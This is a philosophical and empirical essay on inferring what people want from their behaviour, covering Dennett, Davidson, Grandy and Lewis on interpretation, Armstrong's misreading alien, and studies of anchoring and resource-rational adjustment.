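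Dennett thinks there is sometimes no fact about what a person wants, for example when people seem to deceive themselves. In *Real Patterns*, he explains how two interpretations can both be good. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and bets on a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both get rich, and there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. Suppose a woman takes tea on nine days out of ten. Jones thinks she wants tea every day and sometimes slips. Brown has noticed that she takes coffee after a bad night, and thinks she wants it then. If both win their bets, Dennett's view may leave it indeterminate whether she makes a mistake when she takes coffee.

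As Dennett describes him, Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs and wishes are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain, so the success of these interpretations would not settle what is real. On that view, a brain scan could in principle decide between Jones and Brown. Dennett replies that a pattern in behaviour can result from many small processes, none of which resembles it.

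Dennett doesn't think that just any machinery could produce such behaviour. A thermostat would need far more complicated machinery to recognise shivering people, buy fuel and check the weather stripping. A brain has to do much more with a limited number of cells, so it must use compact methods instead of storing an answer for every occasion. Here Dennett treats the machinery as what makes the behaviour possible, not as what determines which wishes an agent has. This is hard to reconcile with his amended definition of intelligence, which would deny intelligence to a lookup machine however well we could predict it from the intentional stance. Someone who excludes that machine because of how it works needs a reason to ignore inner differences between other agents that behave identically.

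### Verdicts on behavioural twins

Functionalists have such a reason to distinguish H from H′. In folk psychology, wishes typically affect what we do through what we believe. Someone who wants nuts pays more for a bar because they think it contains nuts. In H, the nuts affect the price through the modeller, as a wish for nuts would. In H′, the wheel's number affects the price through the modeller, and the nuts affect it by a different route.

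This gives some support to Armstrong's assumption α, that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to what the buyer wants. But folk psychology also allows for people who enjoy salted chocolate without noticing the salt, so it supports α only as a rule of thumb. Folk psychology is also a theory about humans, so to apply it to H′ we have to assume that H′'s modeller does roughly what belief does in us.

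The views disagree about which pairs of agents can receive different verdicts:

| View | H and H′ | The lookup machine and the person it copies | Exact duplicates in different populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical behaviourism | same | same | same |
| Functionalism applied to each individual | can differ | can differ | same |
| Lewis's population-relative functionalism | can differ | can differ | can differ |
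| Dennett's intentional stance | same | same, unless the amended definition applies | same |

The behaviourists and Dennett accept something close to algorithmic equivalence. They think an observer can be wrong about whether an agent is biased, but that if two agents behave identically, a judgement that is correct for one is also correct for the other.

The Alice who wants love would stop chasing money if a surgeon removed her false belief about how to win Bob. A functionalist would take this as strong evidence that she wanted love all along, because a wish's role includes how it would combine with different beliefs. Dennett could reply that the operation produces an agent with a new policy, whose wishes don't show what the old Alice wanted. That reply is consistent, but we don't normally say that people's basic wishes have changed when they give up a false belief about how to fulfil them.

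## An alien observer who misreads people

People who use folk psychology on one another resemble the people they observe. In 2022 Armstrong imagined an observer who doesn't, an intelligent alien who comes to study humans. She soon notices that they say different things in public than in private, and when upset than when calm. Members of her own species mean what they say in public under strong emotion, and treat calm private talk as little more than good manners, so she concludes that humans do the same.

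Suppose an employee gives a tearful toast to his boss at the office party, then tells his wife that night that the boss is a fool. Most of us would believe what he told his wife. The alien believes the toast because the employee goes out of his way to please the boss, which fits the toast better than the insult. She explains the insult as a ritual by which couples bond. When people write calmly that strong emotion is authentic, she thinks they have accidentally revealed some truth. She knows that emotional public statements often contradict one another, but she has several theories about why, and she finds the contradictions in calm speech harder to explain.

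In the poker example, human observers misjudged an Alice who was not built like them. Here, an alien observer misjudges ordinary people by making the same mistake of assuming that the agents she is watching share her inner design.

### How the theory absorbs corrections

The natural way to correct the alien is to take her aside and explain calmly, but she expects people in calm, private conversations to say things they don't mean. She politely agrees without meaning it, and her teacher goes home believing she has understood. She saves her real opinions for emotional public outbursts, so people may take a long time to discover that they failed to correct her.

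They might then try passionate public speeches. Other people will contradict these, and she has no reason to believe one speaker over another. The speeches will also sound odd, because people composed them calmly and in private for her benefit. She already accepts that her theory is only a rough approximation, so she adds the refinement that emotional public statements of calm private opinions are as insincere as the opinions themselves. Although this refinement makes her harder to correct, Armstrong points out that it is true, since the speeches are about as sincere as the private opinions they express.

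People also understand their own minds poorly, so much of what they first tell her will be vague or wrong, which gives her another reason to discount it. Anthropologists avoid some of these problems by living among the people they study instead of only asking them questions. But they interpret what they see with a human theory of mind, while the alien would have to use her own.

The alien's behaviour confuses people too. If she gives them what they shout for, they can't easily tell whether she is kind but mistaken, or understands them perfectly and is being whimsical.

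### Unlearnable in principle or in practice

Armstrong wrote the story after Rohin Shah asked whether an alien theory of mind would be unlearnable for a very intelligent observer. The answer depends on what "unlearnable" means. The strong claim is that an observer with unlimited time and perfect rationality could not learn it. The weak claim is that a clever, motivated observer with plenty of data could not learn it in a reasonable time.

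A reader challenged the strong claim by proposing to simulate every particle in a person's brain, arguing that they knew their own preferences, so the brain had to contain that information. Armstrong replied that a complete physical description leaves an observer with the same choice of interpretations as a complete program does. The reader came to agree that the simulation would not solve the problem, because someone still has to specify which part of it counts as the feeling of having a preference. They added that a method designed to find human values in a simulated brain would do correspondingly worse on other kinds of mind.

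The strong claim is therefore true of any observer who makes no normative assumptions, human or alien, so it does not show that aliens are especially hard to understand. The weak claim, which is about how many assumptions an observer needs and how easily they can correct bad ones, does show this if it is right. One reader offered humpback whales as evidence, since people have studied their songs for decades without learning what they mean. That is suggestive at best, because we can fail to understand an animal's songs and still know a good deal about what it wants to eat.

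Several readers were surprised that the alien was so sure of herself. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident in her theory, and someone calmly tells her that she has it backwards. Suppose also that the chance of hearing this is 50 per cent if she is right and 90 per cent if she is wrong. By Bayes's rule, her confidence should fall to about 91 per cent, and five such corrections, if independent, should lower it from 95 to about 50 per cent. But the corrections aren't independent. Once she decides that calm people always say this sort of thing, the next correction is equally likely under both theories, so it should not change her confidence.

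A careful alien would notice that her confidence now rests mostly on what her own species is like, and would become less sure of her theory. Armstrong answered that by this stage she might predict people's behaviour better than they can themselves, so whether she is overconfident depends on whether she has the right kind of philosophical doubt. This answer is fair, because accurate predictions do not support her theory over a rival that makes the same predictions. Doubt would keep her from doing much harm without showing her which theory was right.

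Another reader suggested learning what people want by trading with them or watching how they spend scarce energy, rather than by talking to them. Armstrong objected that an alien who did this might conclude that people don't want to be rich, since they ignore opportunities for profit she sees everywhere. The reader replied that the alien could point out an opportunity and see whether people take it. If they do, they probably hadn't noticed it. Armstrong agreed that an observer has to tell whether people haven't noticed an opportunity, don't care about it, or can't plan far enough ahead to take it, but doubted that this was feasible.

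Trade seems more promising in the employee's case. The alien has only seen him with a boss who has power over him, where admiration and fear lead to much the same behaviour. She could offer him an equally good job elsewhere. If he and most others like him left at once, she could still keep her theory, but she would need a new excuse, and probably another for the next experiment.

She could also compare what people say with the facts. One reader suggested finding something people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements are more often true. But to choose that topic, she would need to know people's motives, which are part of what she is trying to learn. She could avoid this problem by checking a large sample of all kinds of factual statements. If calm private statements proved more accurate, her theory would look worse. But she might decide that humans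 use calm speech for facts and emotional speech for wishes, and she has no outside fact to check whether the employee really likes his boss.

Not all humans accept the correction either. One reader said the idea that calm private speech is closer to our real values didn't fit them or many people they knew, who sometimes use excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong had already acknowledged that the truth is much more nuanced than the simple contrast.

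A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* is more optimistic. The commenter thinks an alien could learn what human motivation is much as we learn what a doorknob is, from a few clear, labelled examples and a great deal of unlabelled observation, even if her own motives were nothing like ours. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents. The commenter answered with an example of a new factory worker who follows an experienced colleague around. Now and then the colleague says that a machine is "flooping" and hits it. Nobody defines the word, but the worker gradually connects it with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place. The commenter thinks an alien could learn what "wants to take a walk" means in the same way, and sees no conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the labels supply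 information that observation can't.

That seems right, and it makes the weak claim less plausible for a learner that accepts the labels. But the alien in the story might not accept them. One of the commenter's sample labels is that someone in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" probably does want to do it. If a person calmly tells the alien this, she will treat it as another polite thing people say.

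### Interpreting a stranger from nothing

Philosophers had already asked how anyone could interpret a complete stranger. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without dictionaries or related languages. Donald Davidson broadened the problem to include the speaker's beliefs and called it *radical interpretation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, we cannot tell what a speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa.

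Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, which tells us to interpret the speaker as largely rational and as believing mostly what is true by our own lights. The interpreter then works as follows:

1. Find sentences that the speaker holds true.
2. Assume that in simple cases she holds them true because they are. If she makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit appears, guess that they are about rabbits.
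3. Test the guesses against what she says next, and revise the meanings.
4. Use the revised meanings to revise the beliefs, and repeat until both settle down.

*The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication* (Dresner, 2011) explains that, for Davidson, we can only recognise a mistake against a large background of agreement, so charity in this sense is not a matter of kindness. If we thought a stranger was wrong about nearly everything she said about rabbits, we would have no reason to think she was talking about rabbits. Most of the beliefs in this background are trivial, such as the belief that the cat is on the table.

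Some critics call the principle of charity a kind of intellectual imperialism, because it seems to turn every foreign outlook into the interpreter's own. Dresner reports one reply, that people who agree about cats and tables can still disagree about ethics or metaphysics. In *Rationality and Charity*, Thagard and Nisbett argue that strong versions of the principle are likely to block our understanding of human behaviour and our attempts to improve it. They favour a moderate version that allows us to call people irrational when the evidence supports it. Davidson's view still has defenders, including Avramides (2025), who agrees in *Charity Goes Deep* that charity is not optional.

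The principle of charity would settle only a few of the alien's cases. If the boss is plainly a fool, it supports the interpretation that the employee knows this. But suppose the employee says in public that he hopes the boss will stay for ever, and in private that he hopes the boss will leave. The principle doesn't help the alien decide which hope is real, because hopes are neither true nor false, and a reasonable person who agrees with the alien about all the ordinary objects in the office could have either one.

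Richard Grandy proposed a different principle in 1973. According to Siantonas (2023), Grandy thought we interpret people mainly to predict what they will do, and that we make these predictions by using ourselves as a model. His *principle of humanity* therefore tells us to choose the interpretation that makes the connections among a person's beliefs, wishes and the world as similar to ours as possible. Siantonas gives the example of a translation in which a man wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal. The translation would be useless because we couldn't predict what such a man would do next.

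### The man with a martini

Grandy's example shows how the two principles differ. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but another man drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him, is one.

If we interpret Paul so that as much of what he says as possible is true, he is talking about the man in the garden, but hardly anyone would accept this interpretation. According to the principle of humanity, we should ask what we would believe in Paul's place. We would have no opinion about a man we had never seen or heard of, but we might easily mistake the profession of someone in front of us. So Paul means the man in front of him and is wrong about his profession.

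Now suppose Paul wants to discuss Plato with the philosopher he has just mentioned, and walks up to the man he can see. Both readings find a mistake, but not the same one:

| | Whom Paul means | What he believes | His walk across the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, as counting truths | the man in the garden | true | takes him to the wrong man |
| Humanity | the man in front of him | false | takes him to the man he means |

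A friend who accepted the first reading would send Paul out to the garden because he had taken a wrong turn, while one who accepted the second would tell him that the man in front of him is not a philosopher.

Grandy was criticising Quine's principle, as he understood it. Davidson's principle is close to Grandy's, because it allows for mistakes that an interpreter can explain rather than simply counting truths. But Davidson still relied on truth heavily enough to suggest that nobody has ever really believed the earth is flat, since a person that wrong would hardly be talking about the earth. Siantonas objects that people had no particular reason to doubt a flat earth until someone compared the stars seen from distant places, and that Aristotle argued against named thinkers who believed the earth was flat.

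The principle of humanity leads to the better verdict on Paul, but it doesn't help the alien, because she already follows it. She asks what she would mean by a tearful toast or a calm remark at bedtime, and her answers are correct about herself. When humans use the principle to interpret other humans, they are following the human-likeness assumption as a rule, and it works only as well as the interpreter resembles the person being interpreted.

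### What would make an interpretation correct

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, sets aside the practical question of how we could find out what someone thinks. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the position of every particle, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposes six constraints:

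- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, allowing for the life he has had.
- *Rationalisation*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of one another.
- *Generativity*: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: what he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.
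- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

His version of charity is close to Grandy's principle. Some common way of learning from evidence should lead from our experience to our beliefs, and from Karl's experience to his. Some common set of basic values should then lead from our beliefs to our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to his. The match need only be approximate, since Karl's upbringing may or may not have taught him to distrust hasty generalisations or to enjoy raw eel.

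The alien and her human teachers could both accept the manifestation principle, but they disagree about when people have a special reason to hide what they think. We suspect the employee at the party because we think he fears for his job, but to know that, we must already know something about what he wants. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything he does and everything that has happened to him, treating speech as just one more kind of behaviour, and then to work out what his words mean. This is good advice for the alien, and it supports the reader who wanted her to offer people trades. She would still need rationalisation and charity to get from behaviour to desires, and she would apply charity by her own standards. Lewis answers the complaint that our standards are only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?", and the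 alien could defend her standards in the same way.

Lewis also doubts that two really different interpretations could ever satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He says that if someone proved they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that opposite reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and Lewis could reply that an anti-rational Karl violates rationalisation. That is a good reply, but in making it he would concede their point that the observer has to bring in such principles. He is confident that there are always enough of them to leave one answer, and he admits that this is a matter of faith by calling it a credo.

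Davidson was less worried by rival interpretations. He compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison works if we can convert one interpretation into the other without losing anything. It doesn't work for the employee, because someone who wanted to help him would keep his boss under one interpretation and remove the boss under the other.

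### Ranking choices of sweets and electric shocks

Lewis drew his constraints from common sense, and psychologists have tested how people use it to interpret a simple choice. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 undergraduates to rank 47 cards. Each card showed the options open to an imaginary person and the one that person had taken, which always included an item X. For 43 of the students, the items were sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. For the other 42, the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and the ranking was by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for X.

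The researchers compared these rankings with a model that assumes people choose by the softmax rule, with σ set to 1 and the value U of each option equal to the total value of its items. The model then uses Bayes's rule to infer the items' values from the choice. Suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40 per cent chance that it is worth 2. If she takes X when she could have had A or B, the chance that X is worth 2 to her rises to about 56 per cent. If she takes a bag containing X and A instead of a bag containing B, it rises less, since she may have wanted A or just more sweets.

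After the researchers removed five outliers, the rank correlation between the model and the average student was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would mean the same order. They also tested a rival model based only on features of the choice, such as how many items the person took or gave up. They fitted it to some of the cards and tested it on others, where it averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. The first model again averaged 0.98 and 0.90 on the test cards, without fitting.

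The students' methods varied more with shocks than with sweets. A single feature, though not always the same one, described 21 of the 39 remaining students better than the model did. The average correlation between one student's ranking and the group's was 0.90 for sweets but 0.76 for shocks.

In a second experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 160 people online to compare two choosers. In one comparison, Lee takes a bag with X and A and gives up two bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes X alone and gives up two single sweets. Lee gives up more, which suggests a stronger liking for what he took, but Rachel's choice is clearer evidence of a liking for X. An earlier theory did not specify which consideration should count for more. The model assigns Rachel the stronger preference for X, and participants on average did the same.

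A third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If Rachel always takes what she likes best, we learn nothing new from seeing her make the same choice again. But the 30 participants thought repeated choices were stronger evidence, and in all eight comparisons their answers differed from what we would expect if they assumed perfect choice. They seem to allow for slips or for reasons they can't see. The experiment doesn't show which, so we don't know whether they would call an odd choice a mistake.

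These results show that people share a method, at least for sweets, but not that the method is accurate, because the choosers were imaginary and had no real preferences to infer. An observer who reversed the sign of U in the softmax rule would assume that people tend to take what they like least. After seeing X chosen over A and B, this observer would lower the chance that X is worth 2 from 40 to about 25 per cent. A group of such observers could agree with one another as closely as the students did.

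To test observers' accuracy, researchers could have people choose sweets, ask them which ones they like, and compare their answers with the observers' guesses. This test is sensible for most purposes, but it assumes that people report their tastes correctly, whereas the alien would instead want them to shout their answers in front of a crowd.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Jern and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, which found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their guesses about what others thought of the same candidates, even when the others had voted differently. If everyone in a group likes a candidate, they may all overestimate how much an outsider likes that candidate, and find their agreement reassuring.

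Armstrong sometimes treats agreement among humans as more than evidence that they are reading someone correctly. On this view, human theories of mind are so alike, and fit so well with how people interpret themselves, that they define a rough standard, and misreading someone means departing from it. Where humans agree about other humans, they would then be right by definition. This explains how the alien can be wrong even though her predictions are excellent. But the standard is itself a normative assumption, and it covers only humans, so if the same students all agreed that an alien was flattering them, they could still be wrong.

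### Wishes in the weather and wishes in people

People regularly apply their theory of mind to things that aren't human. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong lists the wind, the stars, the stock market and animals. Reading human motives into something that lacks them is *anthropomorphism*, and the opposite error, failing to see them in people who have them, is *dehumanisation*. Armstrong compares the two to false positives and false negatives. If we weakened our tendency to see motives, we would make fewer mistakes about the wind and more about one another. Armstrong takes this as a sign that our theory of mind is a product of human evolution, not something any rational observer would arrive at by logic.

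The trade-off holds only as long as we learn nothing new about the things we are judging. Another commenter on the essay noted that as people discover how a natural process works, they stop treating it as an agent. A sailor who learns about air pressure can stop explaining the wind as anger without getting worse at recognising anger in the captain. Evidence about what is inside a thing, and not just how it behaves, would also have helped with the non-human Alice.

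The commenter who told the factory story disagreed with Armstrong about dehumanisation, arguing that people partly choose whether to empathise. A torturer finds empathy painful and learns to stop, while a child enjoys empathising with a teddy bear and carries on. Someone who has stopped empathising may still understand motives quite well. For example, a prison guard who feels nothing for the prisoners can still see that one of them is trying to escape.

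Armstrong agreed that feeling for people and understanding them are different, and was concerned with cases where understanding fails too. People tend to see a hostile group as united and often openly evil. Armstrong also says that torturers extract less true information than ordinary interrogators, and that the number of psychopaths in prison shows how badly psychopaths pursue their goals. The prison example is weak, because psychopaths who pursue their goals successfully are less likely to be imprisoned. The hostile group is a better example, and it seems to involve both errors at once. Observers overlook its members' separate wishes and credit the group with a single will, much as people once credited the weather with a will.

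## Anchored estimates in real people: error or best use of a limited mind

Armstrong's chocolate buyers anchor because their designer fed a random number into the price. Nobody has a comparable diagram of a real shopper's mind, and researchers still disagree about how much irrelevant numbers affect people, and why. The answer matters for rules that separate preferences from biases, because almost everyone calls anchoring a bias. If anchoring turned out to be a sensible way of using a limited mind, a rule that classed it as a bias might be wrong.

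In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. When they then asked for the exact figure, people's estimates leaned towards the wheel's number, although everyone could see it was random.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested anchoring on what people would pay, rather than on a question with a right answer. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would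 pay. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and the rules of sale made it best for students to state their true maximum.

Students whose digits were above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others. The fifth of the class with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. The correlation between digits and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other one. They seemed to know which products they liked better without knowing how much any product was worth to them.

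Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness* and illustrate it with a woman whose digits are 25. She would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. When asked whether she would buy the average wine for $25, she could answer either way. Suppose she says yes. She then has to price both wines above $25, and the rare one higher. If her digits had been 08, she could have said yes and still named much lower prices for both.

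In a second experiment, researchers played a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people at MIT. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and named no price to the rest. Over nine trials with sounds of different lengths, participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group given no price. Participants had just heard the sound, so they can't have been guessing what it was like.

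Someone who watched only one of the students would see a consistent buyer who pays more for better goods, and couldn't tell that the level of the prices came from a social security number. Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves need not reveal what consumers truly prefer. They cite Gary Becker's 1962 observation that even shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would buy less of a good as its price rose.

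### Weaker effects in later studies

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the pricing experiment in a laboratory at UCLA. A computer gave each student a random number from 0 to 99 in place of the social security digits. In one version, 78 students stated the most they would pay. Their prices for the three goods most like the original ones hardly followed the number:

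| Average price offered | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, Ariely and colleagues | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Keyboard, Fudenberg and colleagues | $30.70 | $28.31 |
| Chocolates, Ariely and colleagues | $9.55 | $20.64 |
| Chocolates, Fudenberg and colleagues | $4.82 | $4.19 |
| Design book, Ariely and colleagues | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Design book, Fudenberg and colleagues | $7.70 | $6.25 |

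In another version, 79 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell. The six correlations between number and price ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the goods with lotteries, they found no anchoring. They accept that moving the experiment out of the classroom and changing some of the goods might explain the difference, which would mean the original effect is fragile.

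Some reported failures to replicate may not be real failures. The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List also published a replication that they considered unsuccessful. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that its results were entirely consistent with the original ones. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) describe the wider evidence as robust for classic anchoring tasks but inconsistent for judgements of preference.

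The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results. On average, people who saw a high number gave estimates 0.825 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one, so a typical person in the high group gave a higher estimate than roughly 80 per cent of the low group. The effect remains large after correcting for unpublished null results, but it seems to shrink or disappear when the number is random or people have money at stake. The social security experiment had both features, so its very large effect is unusual. We can be confident that numbers pull people's estimates towards them in general, but much less confident that an obviously random number can treble what someone will pay for a keyboard.

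### The best program for a given machine

Suppose that a number does pull someone's estimate. To call this an error, we need a standard that the person has missed. The classical standard is the answer that a reasoner with unlimited time and memory would give. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard, *bounded optimality*, for judging artificial agents. A chess computer that has to move within a minute can't examine every line of play, so they ask whether it is running the best program that a computer of its kind could run:

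l\* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and Agent(l, M) is the behaviour of M when it runs program l. E is the environment, U scores how well things turn out, and V is the behaviour's average score in E. The best program l\* may make mistakes that a faster machine would avoid, but M is still bounded-optimal when it runs l\*, so rationality is relative to the machine.

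Psychologists who apply this idea to people call it *resource rationality*. They often describe anchoring as starting from the anchor and adjusting the estimate step by step. Suppose the anchor is 40 units from the truth and each step halves the remaining gap. The penalty is 1 for each unit of error and c for the time and effort of each step. After k steps, the total penalty is 40/2ᵏ + ck.

| Steps taken | Error left | Total cost if c = 6 | Total cost if c = 1 |
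|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | **22** | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 26.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 31.25 | **6.25** |
| 6 | 0.625 | 36.6 | 6.6 |

If each step of thinking is as bad for a slow thinker as 6 units of error, he should stop after two steps and accept 10 units of anchoring, because a third step would remove only 5 units of error. A quick thinker, for whom a step is only as bad as 1 unit of error, should take five steps. If both stop after two, they give the same answer with the same error, but only the quick thinker has made a mistake.

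The two also need different help. Urging the quick thinker to take three more steps would lower their total cost from 12 to 6.25, but the same advice would raise the slow thinker's from 22 to 31.25. It would be kinder to tell the slow thinker the answer. Neither of them wants an estimate close to the anchor, so a helper who interpreted the remaining 10 units of error as a preference for the anchor would be wrong about both.

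Which program is best for a person depends on the environment as well as the machine it runs on. In a shop, a number next to a product is usually its price and is worth taking into account. A program that lets such numbers influence its estimates may do very well on average and badly on the rare occasion when an experimenter asks about social security digits. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, that failure does not show that the person should be running another program.

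### Predicting buses against the clock

If people stop adjusting when the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the time, they should adjust less when time is penalised more heavily and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a game in which online participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus. Participants saw a timetable, ten past departures and the time the commuter reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline to make their prediction. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. In some rounds the researchers deducted 30 points per second of thought, in others 10 points per unit of error, in others both, and in the rest neither.

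For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 24 who understood the rules. They gave participants no anchor but inferred one from the pattern of errors, estimating that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes. The second experiment had 43 people after exclusions. Before each prediction, the researchers asked whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. The later anchor raised the average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes.

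The researchers then estimated how far people moved from the anchor towards the correct time, as a percentage of the whole distance:

| Points deducted for | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Neither | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Time only | 19.6 | 24.5 |

Resource rationality predicts this order. People moved furthest from the anchor when they lost points only for errors, and least when they lost points only for taking time. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the anchoring "bias" may not be a cognitive bias.

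The percentages themselves are harder to interpret because the computer drew each correct time at random from the bus's range of delays. Even a perfect forecaster would guess too late when the bus was prompt and too early when it was very late, so part of the missing distance comes from chance rather than anchoring. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because chance affects every condition. They show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but not that they stop at the best point. When the researchers charged only for time, people would have earned most by clicking anywhere at once, yet they still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way towards the right answer. Because the experiments used only two levels of each cost, they also can't show whether people fine-tune the number of steps or switch between a quick method and a careful one.

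*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether people adjust in steps. If people move away from an anchor gradually, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to it. Four studies with 898 people found no such effect. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could answer faster, anchoring vanished. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present version of the adjustment model, but they still think models of this kind have the most promise. Limiting people's time is different from charging for it, so their result doesn't directly contradict the bus experiments. But both predictions assume gradual adjustment, and the larger body of evidence goes against it.

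The bus game is also limited evidence about how people price things. A bus leaves at a definite time, so there is a correct answer to adjust towards, but the students who priced keyboards may have had no settled value to find.

### Comparing one thing with another

*Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) models people who are unsure how much they value things. Such people can often tell that one option is better than another even when they can't put a figure on either. In the model, a person starts with a rough prior idea of an option's value and gets a noisy impression of it by thinking. The person then notices whether the option is better or worse than a *reference point*, something familiar such as last year's salary or the last bottle they priced, and combines the prior, the impression and the comparison by Bayes's rule.

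In the simplest case, the person knows the value r of the reference point and never gets the comparison wrong. If thinking alone leaves them with an estimate m and a standard deviation σ, then learning that the option is better raises the estimate to

m + σ·φ(t)/Φ(t), where t = (m − r)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The comparison rules out values below r, so the average of those that remain is higher.

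Suppose a shopper thinks a rare wine is worth about $20 to her, with a standard deviation of $10. If she has just valued an average wine at $25 and is sure the rare one is better, her estimate rises to about $31. If she valued the average wine at $10, it rises only to about $23, even though the rare wine and her first impression of it are the same. She ranks the wines sensibly in both cases, but any accident that influenced the first price also influences the second.

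This clearly explains the coherent half of coherent arbitrariness, but less of the arbitrary half. The model predicts that first valuations will be noisy, but Dean and colleagues note that it does not necessarily predict that random anchors will determine them. Someone who reasoned by Bayes's rule and knew her social security digits were random would ignore them.

The model also reinterprets behaviour that economists usually explain by preferences. People tend to value a gamble much less once one of its payoffs falls below zero. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, the reference point changes how much an outcome is worth to people, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. On that account, someone who avoids a loss may be getting what they want. In the model of Dean and colleagues, people are unsure what each payoff is worth to them but know that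 a loss is worse than nothing, and this knowledge lowers their estimate. They then avoid the loss because of a possibly mistaken belief about their own wishes. An adviser who knew exactly what each payoff was worth to them could change their choice under this model but not under prospect theory.

Only the second account predicts that reference points will matter less as people become surer of their values, which partly distinguishes it from the first. Dean and colleagues cite experiments by Graeber and Enke in which comparison effects weakened when the researchers reduced uncertainty. They also cite a finding that doctors' assessments of one patient lean towards their assessment of the previous one, especially when the doctor is tired or inexperienced. But they deliberately left preferences about gains and losses out of the model to see how much information alone could explain, and they accept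 that both may contribute.

If the account is right, a person can have definite preferences and reason well, and still choose the wrong thing because they don't know what their preferences are. This possibility isn't obvious when we model a person as a reward function and a planner.

### A person led by a bloodhound

The model of Dean and colleagues doesn't allow for people responding to a number they know is irrelevant. Cunningham (2015) models that case in *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making*. In this model, two systems in the mind judge something's value in turn. The pre-conscious system has access only to superficial features, but it has learned from long experience how they relate to value. The conscious system has information about the whole situation and receives the pre-conscious system's judgment, but it has no access to the learned associations behind that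 judgment.

In a later note, *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (2024), Cunningham compares this to a person following a scent with a bloodhound on a leash. The dog smells things the person can't, so it is usually wise to follow. Trouble comes when the person knows something that changes what the scent means, such as that someone else is now wearing the quarry's coat. The person can feel the dog pulling but can't tell how much of the pull comes from the coat.

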